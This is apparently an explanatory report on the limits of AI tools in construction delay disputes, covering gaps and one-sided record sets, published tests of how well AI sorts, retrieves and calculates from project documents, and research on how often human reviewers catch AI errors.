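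A tool can confuse superseded revisions with current ones because they look alike. If a folder holds revisions 2, 4 and 5 of the baseline, the tool may take its dates from whichever best matches the question. That could weaken a party's case, because the decision makers in Atanasov's twelve disputes rejected arguments against a contractual baseline unless the baseline lacked important detail or links. Deleting the old revisions would also be a mistake, because they show which plan people were working to at the time.

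Software cannot search a scanned page until it has converted the image into text. The claims consultancy cmajo, in *how we use ai to manage contracts and claims*, lists this conversion as the first step of its automated workflow. If the conversion fails on a handwritten diary, a later search for "crane" finds no entries, just as it would if the crane had never stopped. Drawings are even harder to convert because lines and symbols carry much of their meaning. Newer models can read many images directly, but someone still has to find out which pages they could not read.

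Some records are made after a dispute begins. In a dispute over a packaging plant, the defendant built a database to prove the actual progress of the work, and the claimant objected that some of the database's activity descriptions did not match the schedules. Such a reconstruction may be honest and useful, but the person who made it knew which dates would help their side. A tool that extracts dates from both the reconstruction and a site diary will put them in the same column unless someone has labelled the two sources. The date in a file's properties is a poor guide to when the record was made, because copying or rescanning an old diary can give the file a new date.

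Conflicting records make it possible to choose dates selectively. In the teaching facility dispute, the claimant's expert took the most advantageous date from each of several sources instead of using one source throughout. A language model has no client, but if three documents give different dates for the end of the steelwork and the user asks for one, it may give any of them without mentioning the others.

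### An accurate summary of one side's letters

Suppose the contractor's office sends its analyst the folder of outgoing letters, and nobody notices that the incoming letters are in a different folder. The switchgear drawings went to the engineer on day 0, and the contract allows 15 days to review each submission.

| Day | Contractor's letters, in the file | Engineer's records, missing |
|---|---|---|
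| 0 | Submits the drawings | |
| 8 | | Rejects them because cable sizes are missing |
| 16 | Complains that approval is overdue and the factory cannot start | |
| 18 | | Asks again for the cable sizes |
| 30 | | Logs the corrected drawings as received |
| 40 | | Approves the corrected drawings |
| 41 | Notes the approval on day 40 and claims an extension | |

A language model summarises the file as follows. The contractor submitted the drawings on day 0 and complained on day 16 that approval was overdue. Approval came on day 40, 25 days later than planned, and the contractor claimed an extension. Every date and statement matches the letters, so a checker who compares the summary with them will pass it.

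As before, approval on day 40 means completion on day 100. If path A is on time, the drawings caused all ten days of delay. If the analysis used only the contractor's letters, the engineer would be responsible and the contractor would owe nothing. But the engineer's records show that the two reviews took eight and ten days, both within the limit, and that the contractor spent 22 days correcting its drawings. With those records included, the contractor would owe $200,000 for the ten days, at $20,000 a day.

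The complete file may not end the argument. If the cable sizes were on another sheet, the engineer had no good reason to reject the drawings, and responsibility could move back to the employer. But an analyst who has never seen the rejection cannot ask whether it was justified. The employer's letters alone would be just as misleading if they left out the contractor's reply pointing to the other sheet. Asking the model to be neutral would not help in either case, because the missing letter would still be missing from its input.

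### Silence in the records

A search may find no record of an event because the event did not happen or because nobody wrote it down. The record may also be in a document that the other party holds, or on a page that the software failed to read.

The more likely an event was to be recorded, the more strongly a missing record suggests that it did not happen. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the crane did or did not stop on day 45, and knows that the site manager noted nine stoppages in ten and never invented one. If the diary is complete and has no entry for that day, the chance that the crane stopped falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent (0.1 ÷ 1.1). Now suppose that half of the diary pages never reached the tool and nobody knows which ones. The chance of finding an entry for a real stoppage drops to 45 per cent, so if the tool finds none, there is still a 35 per cent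 chance that the crane stopped (0.55 ÷ 1.55). If the tool also overlooks one entry in five, that chance rises to 39 per cent, not far below the 50 per cent the analyst started with.

A party can lose for lack of records. Mr Justice Akenhead said in *Cleveland Bridge v Severfield-Rowen* (2012), quoted by Boyacioglu and colleagues, that the claiming party must show that the events it complains of actually delayed it. A tribunal may therefore reject a claim as unproved without finding that nothing happened. An expert who writes "the crane did not stop" because a search found no record of a stoppage claims more than the evidence supports.

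An AI prediction could make a reviewer more likely to mistake a gap in the records for a weakness in the claim. In ABA Construction Forum Division 1's *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2026), Sam Barakat, an expert witness and arbitrator, imagines a consultant who sees a tool's estimate that a claim has an 8 per cent chance of being valid before reading the claim. The consultant then treats a missing document as proof of weakness rather than as an administrative slip. The scenario is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to look for gaps before running any tool that scores the claim.

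### Checks to make before the analysis

The Society of Construction Law puts "programme and records" first among its core principles, and its Protocol treats transparency of information as central to both preventing and resolving disputes. For an analyst about to use AI, a practical start is an inventory that counts the records of each type for each month. An invented one for a four-month job might look like this:

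| Record | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native schedule updates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Site diary pages | 22 | 21 | 6 | 20 |
| Contractor's letters | 9 | 14 | 17 | 12 |
| Engineer's letters | 8 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Files with no readable text | 3 | 2 | 41 | 4 |

The third month has no schedule update and few diary pages, but some of the missing pages may be among the 41 unreadable files. The engineer's letters almost stop for two months while the contractor's increase. That could mean the engineer stopped answering, but a missing folder is at least as likely. Ordinary software can count the records, and it should also reconcile the number of files received with the number that the AI tool read, failed to read or skipped.

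The analyst turns these observations into a gap list, which states what is missing, who probably has it, when someone asked for it and what came back. Other gaps show up inside the documents. If the letter numbers skip from 31 to 33, or a letter refers to "your letter of day 8" and the file has no such letter, the analyst knows what to ask for. In the one-sided example, a list of unanswered letters would have prompted the analyst to ask where the engineer's replies were.

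Requests should go to the client first and then, through the lawyers, to the other party. They should name the native schedule files, all updates and the correspondence in both directions. The other party may refuse, but according to Atanasov and colleagues, courts have indicated that refusing to hand over records breaches the duty of trust and cooperation in NEC contracts, a family of standard forms common in Britain. If records are still missing, the expert can say so in the report and show whether the conclusion would change if they went against the client.

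The analyst compares records that different people made for different purposes. If a delivery note, the security guard's gate log and the crane hire invoice all show a delivery on day 90, together they are good evidence of that date. A monthly report adds no further evidence if its date was copied from the site diary. Where records conflict, the analyst should decide which source to prefer before seeing which date helps the client, and then apply that choice throughout.

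### Whether cameras and scans will settle the facts

Much of this work would be easier if projects kept better records from the start. *Automated Management of Time Extension Claims* (2023) lists poor record keeping among six weaknesses of the claims process and describes a web-based system that handles claims while the work is under way. In one case study, the system cut the time needed by 79 per cent and the effort by 52 per cent. The researchers prepared the claim by hand first and then with the system, so part of the saving may have come from familiarity with the claim. Atanasov and Hussey (2025) reviewed 21 cases in *Construction Delay Disputes* and recommend reliable source materials, shared repositories and an agreed protocol for delay analysis. In a survey reported by the trade magazine Construction Management, more than half of the respondents already had a central digital tool for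 tracking changes during a project.

Drones, laser scanners and 360-degree cameras record the work whether or not anyone remembers to write a diary. Nicholas Viljoen, a lawyer at the firm HFW, calls these "reality capture". In *AI is rewriting construction disputes*, he expects daily footage to leave fewer gaps and make it easier for experts to agree on what was built when. He adds that the argument may move to what the camera missed or what the footage means. A contractor that records everything may also film its own defective work.

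The optimistic view is probably right about the dates of physical work. In the sample project, daily scans would show when the steelwork finished, and few experts would dispute that date. The scans would not show why the steel was late unless the cause happened in front of a camera. They would not record the engineer's conditional approval or the rejection of the drawings, because those were communicated by letter.

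Parts of the building models in the FIMViz case study were incomplete and not linked to the project records, so Boyacioglu and colleagues had to add the missing elements themselves. They attributed the gaps to the modellers not knowing that anyone would use the models for delay analysis. A camera installed for security or marketing may likewise point away from the critical work. One party usually owns the footage, so the other may have as much trouble getting it as the parties in Atanasov's disputes had getting native schedule files.

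## How well AI sorts and reads delay documents in tests

Even when an AI tool has the complete file, it may overlook or misread a key letter. Researchers measure how often this happens by testing tools on material for which they already have the answers. Few of these tests use delay claims. The newest tests, from 2026, use legal documents, meeting minutes, drawings and invented schedules. The two tests closest to the reading a delay analyst does are from 2025.

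### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a tool finds. Precision is the share of the documents it flags that are relevant. A tool that flags every document has perfect recall but poor precision. It could get perfect precision by flagging a single obvious letter, but it would then miss nearly all the other relevant documents.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyse a trial by the law firm Redgrave. The firm ran two products of the software company Relativity on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. One product used a language model that followed written instructions. The other was an older classifier that learns from reviewers' decisions, and junior lawyers confirmed what it found. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 of them relevant. The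 published percentages correspond to these counts:

| In the sample of 1,000 | Language model | Older classifier with lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 224 | 120 |
| Relevant documents among them | 64 | 47 |
| Relevant documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |

The language model appears far better at finding relevant documents, though it also selected 160 irrelevant ones. Cormack and Grossman object that the two columns measure different tasks. The junior lawyers had rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert accepted, so the older process could not have reached 70 per cent recall even with perfect software. When the lawyers made the final decisions on both tools' selections, recall was 64 per cent for the older tool and 59.5 per cent for the language model. Without the lawyers, the figures were 97.2 and 88 per cent, although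 the older tool achieved this by selecting about three-quarters of the collection.

Cormack and Grossman have a stake in this argument because they developed a rival method, which matched the language model after learning from 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. But their point about human disagreement holds whichever tool is best. The expert rejected 61 per cent of the documents that the junior lawyers had marked relevant. In an earlier study they cite, even when one person judged the same documents twice, those marked relevant both times made up only 60 to 81 per cent of those marked at least once.

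Recall therefore measures agreement with a particular reader. Two delay analysts deciding which letters are "about delay" would probably disagree on many of them, so a vendor who quotes 90 per cent recall should say who labelled the letters.

### Sorting the documents of two delay disputes

*Empirical Evaluation of Embedding Models in the Context of Text Classification* (Wei, Neary and colleagues, 2025) used 35,543 short passages from emails, PDFs and office files in two finished construction delay disputes. All five researchers work for Ankura, a consultancy that sells dispute services. Human reviewers labelled 4,357 of the passages, or 12 per cent, as related to delay. A program that labelled every passage "not delay" would be right 88 per cent of the time but find no delay-related passages, so accuracy alone would be a useless measure here.

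Classifiers work on numbers, so the team converted each snippet into numbers in four ways. The simplest, a bag of words, counts the words and ignores their order. The other three use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two of the embedding models were fairly small, and the third was a large one from NVIDIA. The team tried two classifiers on each version. Nearest neighbours compares a snippet with the three labelled snippets most like it. Logistic regression learns how strongly each number indicates delay and adds up the results.

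The team first pooled the two disputes, trained the classifiers on two-thirds of the snippets and tested them on the rest. With logistic regression, word counts did about as well as the NVIDIA embeddings and better than the two smaller models. With nearest neighbours, word counts did worst. The team then trained on one dispute and tested on the other, which is closer to an analyst's position at the start of a new case. Word counts did much worse than embeddings in three of these four tests. The exception was logistic regression trained on the larger dispute, which had 3,595 delay snippets, compared with 762 in the smaller one. In that test, word counts and the three embedding models performed similarly over most of the range.

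Vocabulary probably explains the difference. In the pooled experiment, the training and test sets both contained snippets from the same dispute, and perhaps from the same letter. A classifier could learn that "switchgear", or the name of a late subcontractor, usually means delay. Those words don't help if the late item in the next dispute is the lifts. Embeddings can still place "the factory cannot start" close to "work is on hold", even though the phrases share no words. A vendor's score from its past cases is therefore weak evidence of how well its tool will do on a new case, unless the vendor trained it on some disputes and tested it on others.

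Wei and colleagues publish curves instead of single scores because users can set a classifier to find more snippets if they accept more false alarms. At a setting with 90 per cent recall, the tool would find about 3,921 of the 4,357 delay snippets and miss about 436. If precision at that setting were 50 per cent, someone would also have to read about 3,921 snippets unrelated to delay.

The 436 missed snippets probably represent fewer than 436 missed events, since people usually write about a serious delay more than once. However, the misses may not be random. In the sample project, the engineer's letter rejecting the switchgear drawings says that cable sizes are missing. Such a letter does not have to mention delay to be evidence that can determine who pays for it.

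Firms that sell document review can also advertise speed and cost. According to *Construction Disputes in 2025* (2025), an article in the consultancy BRG's magazine *ThinkSet*, generative AI can review 100,000 project emails in four working days for about $27,000, compared with seven weeks and $216,000 for lawyers. The article says the technology also improves accuracy but gives no figures for recall or precision, so a client cannot tell how many important emails the cheaper review would miss.

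### Answers drawn from long project records

Many tools that answer analysts' questions about documents use retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits the documents into passages, finds those closest to the question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The model does not receive the passages that the search leaves out.

Kostis, Sanchiz and colleagues (2026), in *Chronological Knowledge Retrieval*, tested such a system on 60 sets of minutes from a completed Belgian building project. The researchers, who came from a university, a research centre and a construction group, built the system themselves. Minutes are awkward to search because later decisions replace earlier ones. In one example, the minutes of November 2023 recorded a request to check how far some sprinkler pipes were from the ceiling. By late January 2024 the entry still carried the November date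 but no longer included the request, so an analyst who opened only the latest minutes would not know what someone had asked for.

To keep the history, the system searches the minutes in batches by date and gives a separate answer for each period. The researchers asked eight questions written by company experts and compared the pages the system found with those that experts had marked. The size of the batches made a large difference:

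| Sets of minutes searched together | Recall | Precision | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 34% | 275 |
| 6 | 57% | 73% | 55 |
| 10 | 43% | 71% | 28 |
| 60 | 18% | 80% | 6 |

Much of the fall in recall occurs because the search passes on at most five passages from each batch, too few to cover a subject that runs through 20 pages of minutes. After some tuning, the researchers settled on batches of ten, with 74 per cent precision and 46 per cent recall. That may be enough for a project manager who wants a quick reminder, but a delay expert who needs every mention of the switchgear would do better with the slower search of one set at a time, which takes less than five minutes a question.

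The test was small, with only eight questions about one project, and it used language models from the ageing Llama 3 family. The researchers did not score the written answers. They also excluded periods with no relevant pages from the scoring, so the figures do not measure how often the system would invent an event for a month with none recorded.

Newer models can take in a long file without a search step, but they leave things out. *Gavel* (2026) tested 12 models on summaries of legal cases, using a checklist of the facts each summary should contain. With files of about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 63.6 per cent. With files of about 512,000 tokens, its recall fell to 47.9 per cent, while its precision rose slightly, from 63.4 to 68.1 per cent. The model mainly left facts out rather than inventing them. Its summaries grew only from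 405 to 560 words although the files were 16 times as long, so asking for a separate summary of each month might recover some of the missing facts.

As with the one-sided file of letters, a checker who looks up only what the summary mentions will not find what it leaves out.

### Checking drawings against specifications

Some delay disputes depend on whether an engineer had reason to reject a submission, such as switchgear drawings, for not meeting the specification. Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents*, tested four recent models from Google and OpenAI on 160 checks of this general type, from 29 construction projects. The checks came from *AEC-Bench* (2026), a collection of 196 tasks prepared by experts in the field. The models had to rely on text and images from each project's files, and a fixed-rule program turned their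 findings into one of four verdicts: meets, does not meet, missing information or uncertain.

The Cocoon Lab team had built the checking system and wanted to know how best to use a limit of four images per task. On the first six projects, verdicts were 10.6 percentage points more accurate with one whole page and three close-ups than with four whole pages. On 23 other projects, accuracy was 4.1 points lower with the close-ups, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The team used only two of the models in the second test and asked each question once, which may explain part of the change. Even so, gains from tuning a product on a handful of projects may not carry over to others.

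The models' errors matter more to a delay expert than the image settings. The models often passed defective documents and rarely identified the exact defects that the experts had listed. Running the same check five times did not solve the problem, because agreement between runs was a poor guide to whether the verdict was right. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The correct verdict was "does not meet" in 126 of the 160 tasks, so a program that always gave that verdict would be right 79 per cent of the time.

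In the sample project, a false pass on the switchgear drawings would wrongly make the ten days of delay look like the employer's responsibility.

### Labelling the causes of delay

Ivanović, Nedeljković and Stojadinović (2025), in *Digital Support in the Construction Industry*, gave GPT-4 a harder sorting task. They used 2,912 statements from 126 sets of minutes from a large infrastructure project. People had already given each statement a code for one cause of delay, or "N/A" if none applied. GPT-4 received the list of codes and one statement at a time, without labelled examples. The researchers compared its choices on a test set with those of DREAM, a model they had built in 2022 and trained on labelled statements from road projects.

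DREAM mixed up similar causes and found almost none of the rare ones, those with fewer than 20 examples. GPT-4 confused fewer similar causes and raised recall for rare causes above 0.50. That is an improvement for a model with no special training, but recall just above 0.50 still means that the model misses almost half of the cases. The figure is also unstable with so few examples, since one more correct answer for a cause that appears in 18 statements raises recall by nearly six percentage points.

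Ivanović and colleagues write in the abstract that GPT-4 "outperforms" DREAM, but in the results section they write only that it "narrows the gap" to models trained for the task and performs comparably to them. They give no overall recall or precision that would show which description is right. They attribute the remaining errors to ambiguous language in the minutes, not to the model. They may be right, but they do not report whether a second person would have chosen the same codes.

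Showing the model each statement without its context makes the test artificial and unfairly hard. "Approval still outstanding" could mean that the engineer is slow or that the contractor has not sent the corrected drawings. A human reader would check the lines above it or last month's minutes. A current model could read those too, so these results probably understate what AI can now do with the same records.

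An earlier experiment had higher scores on a simpler task. In *Automatic Inference of Construction Delays through Analysis of Weekly Progress Reports*, Pal, Murguia and Middleton (2024) used GPT-3.5 on 44 weekly reports from an office development in London. The model extracted 562 problems and sorted them into ten broad causes, such as labour, materials and weather. The Cambridge researchers labelled 157 of the problems by hand and found average precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.97. Those figures cover only the sorting, so the recall doesn't account for problems that the model failed to extract from the reports.

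Pal and colleagues then divided the days of delay among the types of problem according to how many of each were reported. If a project lost four days in a week and three of the five reported problems concerned planning, they attributed 2.4 days to planning (3/5 × 4). This method may help a manager see which problems keep recurring, but it fails as delay analysis because a single late approval on the critical path can cause all four days of delay while the other four problems use up float.

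Some systems also report confidence in their own answers, which is not the same as accuracy. *Automated Schedule Enrichment from Daily Progress Reports* (2026) describes a language model combined with a knowledge graph, a structured map of how terms and facts relate. The system linked 173 daily reports to a project's schedule, with a median confidence of 0.825 on 1,000 activities. This does not mean that 82.5 per cent of the links were correct, and someone would have to compare a set of links with the reports to find out how many were.

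### Reading and calculating schedules

The strongest current models do well on small scheduling calculations. *Can AI Be Trusted With Schedule Analysis?* (Zouaghi, June 2026) reports a test of 15 models on critical paths, float, progress updates and related figures. Zouaghi, a project controls practitioner, gave the models no calculators or scheduling software and compared their answers with those of a program that calculates by fixed rules. The scores varied so widely that it matters a great deal which model an expert used. Out of a possible 1, Fable 5 scored 0.95, ChatGPT-5.5 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.59, while several lighter models scored below 0.25.

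A model's settings also affect its score. According to a July follow-up, *Updated AI Scheduling Benchmark Leaderbord with New OpenAI 5.6 Sol/Terra/Luna*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.893 at its highest level of reasoning effort and 0.758 at a middle level. Newer versions are not always better. In another post, *AI Scheduling Benchmark Leaderbord with recent releases*, Zouaghi found that Gemini 3.6 Flash was right 62 per cent of the time at high effort, against 82 per cent for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that its arithmetic with calendars and working days "collapsed". Such an error could easily decide a claim. Fifteen working days on a five-day week is 21 calendar days, so a model that confuses the two would put the deadline for reviewing the switchgear drawings six days too early.

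These are forum posts by one person, who describes the work as independent research and does not publish the questions. Zouaghi would use the best models for a first look at the logic of small, clean schedules, but would verify the numbers with scheduling software.

Large schedules written out in words are much harder for AI. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), by an independent researcher and a Berkeley engineer, tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems, each requiring a complete schedule that broke none of the rules. As in Jain and Wetter's earlier test, the models could not use other software. GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule in 55.9 per cent of cases, and the average across all models was 15.2 per cent. On project schedules with fixed durations and limited resources, such as crews or cranes, GPT-5.5 solved 57 per cent of the easy problems, 23 per cent of the medium ones and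 4 per cent of the hard ones.

Wording affected the results too. Sharma and Sharma rewrote 470 of the problems with new names, new phrasing and a different order of rules, without changing the underlying problems. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 84.0 to 61.5 per cent. When only the order of the rules changed, the number of rules broken by five of the 13 models changed by more than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 was not one of the five. Two experts who paste the same activities into a chatbot in a different order could therefore get different schedules.

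Neither test is a good measure of what a model can do with scheduling software. Building a valid schedule under resource limits is also harder than tracing the critical path through an existing one. Zouaghi ran a separate test in which models could write and run code to allocate limited resources. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored only 0.59 unaided, came first and found the best possible answer.

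*Developing Critical Thinking in Engineering Management through AI-Based Scheduling Assignments* (Vesali, 2025) describes a classroom exercise with a much smaller problem. Students at The Citadel, an American college, gave a ten-activity scheduling problem to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini and PMI Infinity. All four gave the correct duration of 20 weeks, but only Copilot identified the correct critical path. As with the misread approval date, a reader could not have detected the error from the total alone. Those versions are now old, and current models would probably do better.

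Checking whether a schedule makes sense takes knowledge of construction as well as arithmetic. *Feasibility Study on the Application of Large Language Models to Scheduling Operations* (2026) describes a trial in which language models reviewed schedules exported from Microsoft Project. Giving the model written review standards improved its comments on logic and consistency, though the abstract gives no scores. It concludes that language models cannot yet replace scheduling software or human review.

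### Disputed questions have no answer key

All of these tests need a correct answer to compare with the model's. Scheduling software can calculate the correct critical path. For the cause of a delay, the closest these studies have to a correct answer is a label on a sentence in the minutes. None of the tests requires a model to show that a particular event delayed completion, or to work out what would have happened without it.

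Concurrent delay is harder still to test because the legal rules for overlapping delays differ, and researchers would have to choose one before they could mark an answer right or wrong. They could check answers against past judgments, but published judgments may be in a model's training data, and arbitration awards are often confidential.

The tests also don't check whether what the records say is true. A classifier that labels the contractor's complaint of day 16 as "about delay" is marked correct whether or not the complaint was fair. In a dispute, the other party may reject all of it. An analyst has to decide how much weight the letter deserves, and no score in these studies reflects that decision.

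No one tested how AI-assisted findings stand up to cross-examination, either. In July 2026 Zouaghi suggested forensic scheduling as a possible next benchmark, but testing only the model would cover just part of the problem, because an advocate questions the expert, not the model. A realistic test would have to include the expert and measure whether they noticed the tool's mistakes before signing the report.

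## How often people catch a computer's mistakes when they check its work

Experiments in medicine, forensic science and office work suggest that people who check an AI tool's output miss many of its mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people with this bias also discount information that contradicts the computer.

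*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst enters day 30 in the schedule because the tool gave that date. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the computer did not flag, as when an analyst reads only the letters on the tool's list and never learns that the engineer rejected the switchgear drawings.

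### Fingerprints, faces and computer rankings

Fingerprint examiners work from a computer's ranked list, much as an analyst works from a ranked list of letters. The Automated Fingerprint Identification System searches a database for prints that resemble a mark from a crime scene and ranks the candidates. The examiner then decides whether any of them match. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) examines whether the ranking influences that decision.

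*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), the full project report, describes the main experiment. Twenty-three qualified examiners, who thought they were doing ordinary casework, each compared 160 fingerprint marks with lists of 10 or 20 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. The researchers placed the true match at or near the top of some lists and at or near the bottom of others, and left it out of most.

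The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches, or 27 per cent, either by ruling them out or by calling them inconclusive. The marks were of medium or low quality, so this is not a normal error rate. Overall, the order of the list made no difference to the miss rate, which was 26.2 per cent for matches at the top and 26.3 per cent for those at the bottom. But when examiners worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match if it was not in first place.

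The examiners also declared 49 false matches, which were concentrated at the top of the list, even in some cases where the true match was further down. However, 37 of the 49 may have been clerical slips, so the evidence for this effect comes from few cases. A hurried analyst could make a similar mistake by reading the first few letters that a tool lists carefully and skimming the rest.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, ran a similar test with faces. They asked 149 members of the public, not examiners, to compare a robber caught on camera with three candidates, who had been randomly assigned computer confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the highest-scoring face as the most similar, at 4.21 out of 7 against 3.20 for the lowest. But the scores did not affect whom they identified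 as the robber. The three candidates received 34.5, 31.8 and 33.6 per cent of the identifications, all of which were wrong.

Background information had a larger effect. In a second task, the candidate with an invented record of similar crimes received 51.2 per cent of the identifications, about twice as many as either of the other two candidates. The comparison with the first task is rough because the two tasks used different faces. A delay expert gets the same kind of information when a client mentions that the contractor is always late.

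### Experience and wrong advice

Experienced professionals resist wrong advice better than beginners, but they still often follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

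Computers can also draw attention away from what they fail to mark. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older study in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found without help.

In a recent trial of a more accurate system, pathologists rarely lost accuracy by adopting the AI's errors, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in 12 of those, or one in ten. Tools used on delay claims misread or miss documents more often, so the same habits of checking would let more errors through.

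### Reviewing what a language model wrote

In the most discouraging study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues had planted, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The earlier calculation for an eight-stage delay analysis assumed that each check would catch four in five errors, which left 97 per cent of analyses free of error. At the physicians' rate, 89 or 90 per cent would be free of error, compared with 85 per cent with no checks.

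Other reviewers have done much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Clinicians who check notes about their own patients may remember what was said, whereas a delay expert was usually not on site when the engineer and the contractor discussed the drawings.

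The trial closest to legal document work also had encouraging results. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to check whether debt claims met seven legal requirements. The files averaged about 55 pages, and the students had up to ten minutes for each. For half of the reviews, the students used an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which gave a recommendation and highlighted the supporting passage in the file. The researchers planted no errors, so the mistakes were the assistant's own.

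Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took 25.9 per cent less time. One requirement was similar to checking an approval date. The students had to find the date of the last payment, confirm it against the evidence and decide whether the claim was in time. The published rates correspond to roughly these counts:

| Date of last payment, 204 reviews in each group | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
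|---|---|---|
| Defective claims missed, out of 32 | 3 | 1 |
| Sound claims wrongly rejected, out of 172 | 42 | 23 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 88% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The assistant alone scored 87 per cent, so the students added little to its accuracy on this requirement. Worledge and colleagues found that users caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that unaided students had answered correctly. Both groups missed half of the defects in the debt's chain of ownership, though there were only six to find.

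Wiles and colleagues gave 1,261 managers and executives 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, describes the documents as human resources or finance documents. According to the magazine Success, the researchers told some participants that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that a colleague named Alex had, and the rest that an AI team member named Alex-3 had. The researchers counted 813 responses as reliable.

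Presenting the AI as an employee rather than a tool generally made little difference, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). The exception was managers whose companies already put AI agents on the organisation chart, who checked the work of Alex-3, the AI "employee", 16 per cent less intensively than that of the unnamed tool. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent fewer errors were found when the AI was presented as an employee, but this should not be read as a general effect because the difference across the whole sample was small. A consultancy that introduces its document tool as a new member of the team should still be wary of less careful checking.

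In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark and told them that either a person or an AI had given it. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought it came from an AI.

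The task in *Bias in the Loop* is even closer to checking a chronology. The study's 2,784 participants checked whether an AI had extracted the right values from tables in companies' emissions reports. They corrected fewer wrong values when a correction took extra effort, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Analysts could likewise correct fewer errors if a delay tool let them accept day 30 with one click but required a new date, a source and a reason to change it.

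### When the pair does better than either alone

A person using AI usually does better than a person without it, but often worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

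Suppose an analyst gets 80 per cent of dates right, a model gets 90 per cent, and the analyst using the model gets 86 per cent. The analyst has improved, but some of the analyst's changes to the model's answers were wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues do not list the models tested in the 420 papers they reviewed. The paper names GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra because those models carried out the review. Only peer-reviewed experiments qualified, and publication takes time, so many of the models tested are probably older than those in use now. Results also varied widely between experiments.

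*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already found this pattern in experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), when the person was better than the AI, the two together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

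Medical trials show that a strong model's advantage can be lost when physicians use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

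These results suggest that in delay work an expert adds most where they have better judgment than the tool, perhaps on whether the engineer had good reason to reject the drawings. The expert may introduce errors by overruling the tool on dates in clean, typed minutes, which is a reason to recheck the minutes before changing a date. It is still worth involving the expert, because the tool's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will read an unusual letter, and because someone has to explain the finding to the tribunal.

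*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Deciding first and following links

Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that people over-rely on a computer less when they must reach their own view before seeing its answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested ways of combining clinicians and AI in diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial did not show that clinicians and AI together did better than the AI alone.

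*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint service whose examiners analyse the mark before they see any candidate print. The service is also considering whether to hide the computer's scores and shuffle its list of candidates, but wants more research first. A delay expert cannot read 40,000 documents before using the software, but could work out the critical path and the most important dates before looking at the software's version.

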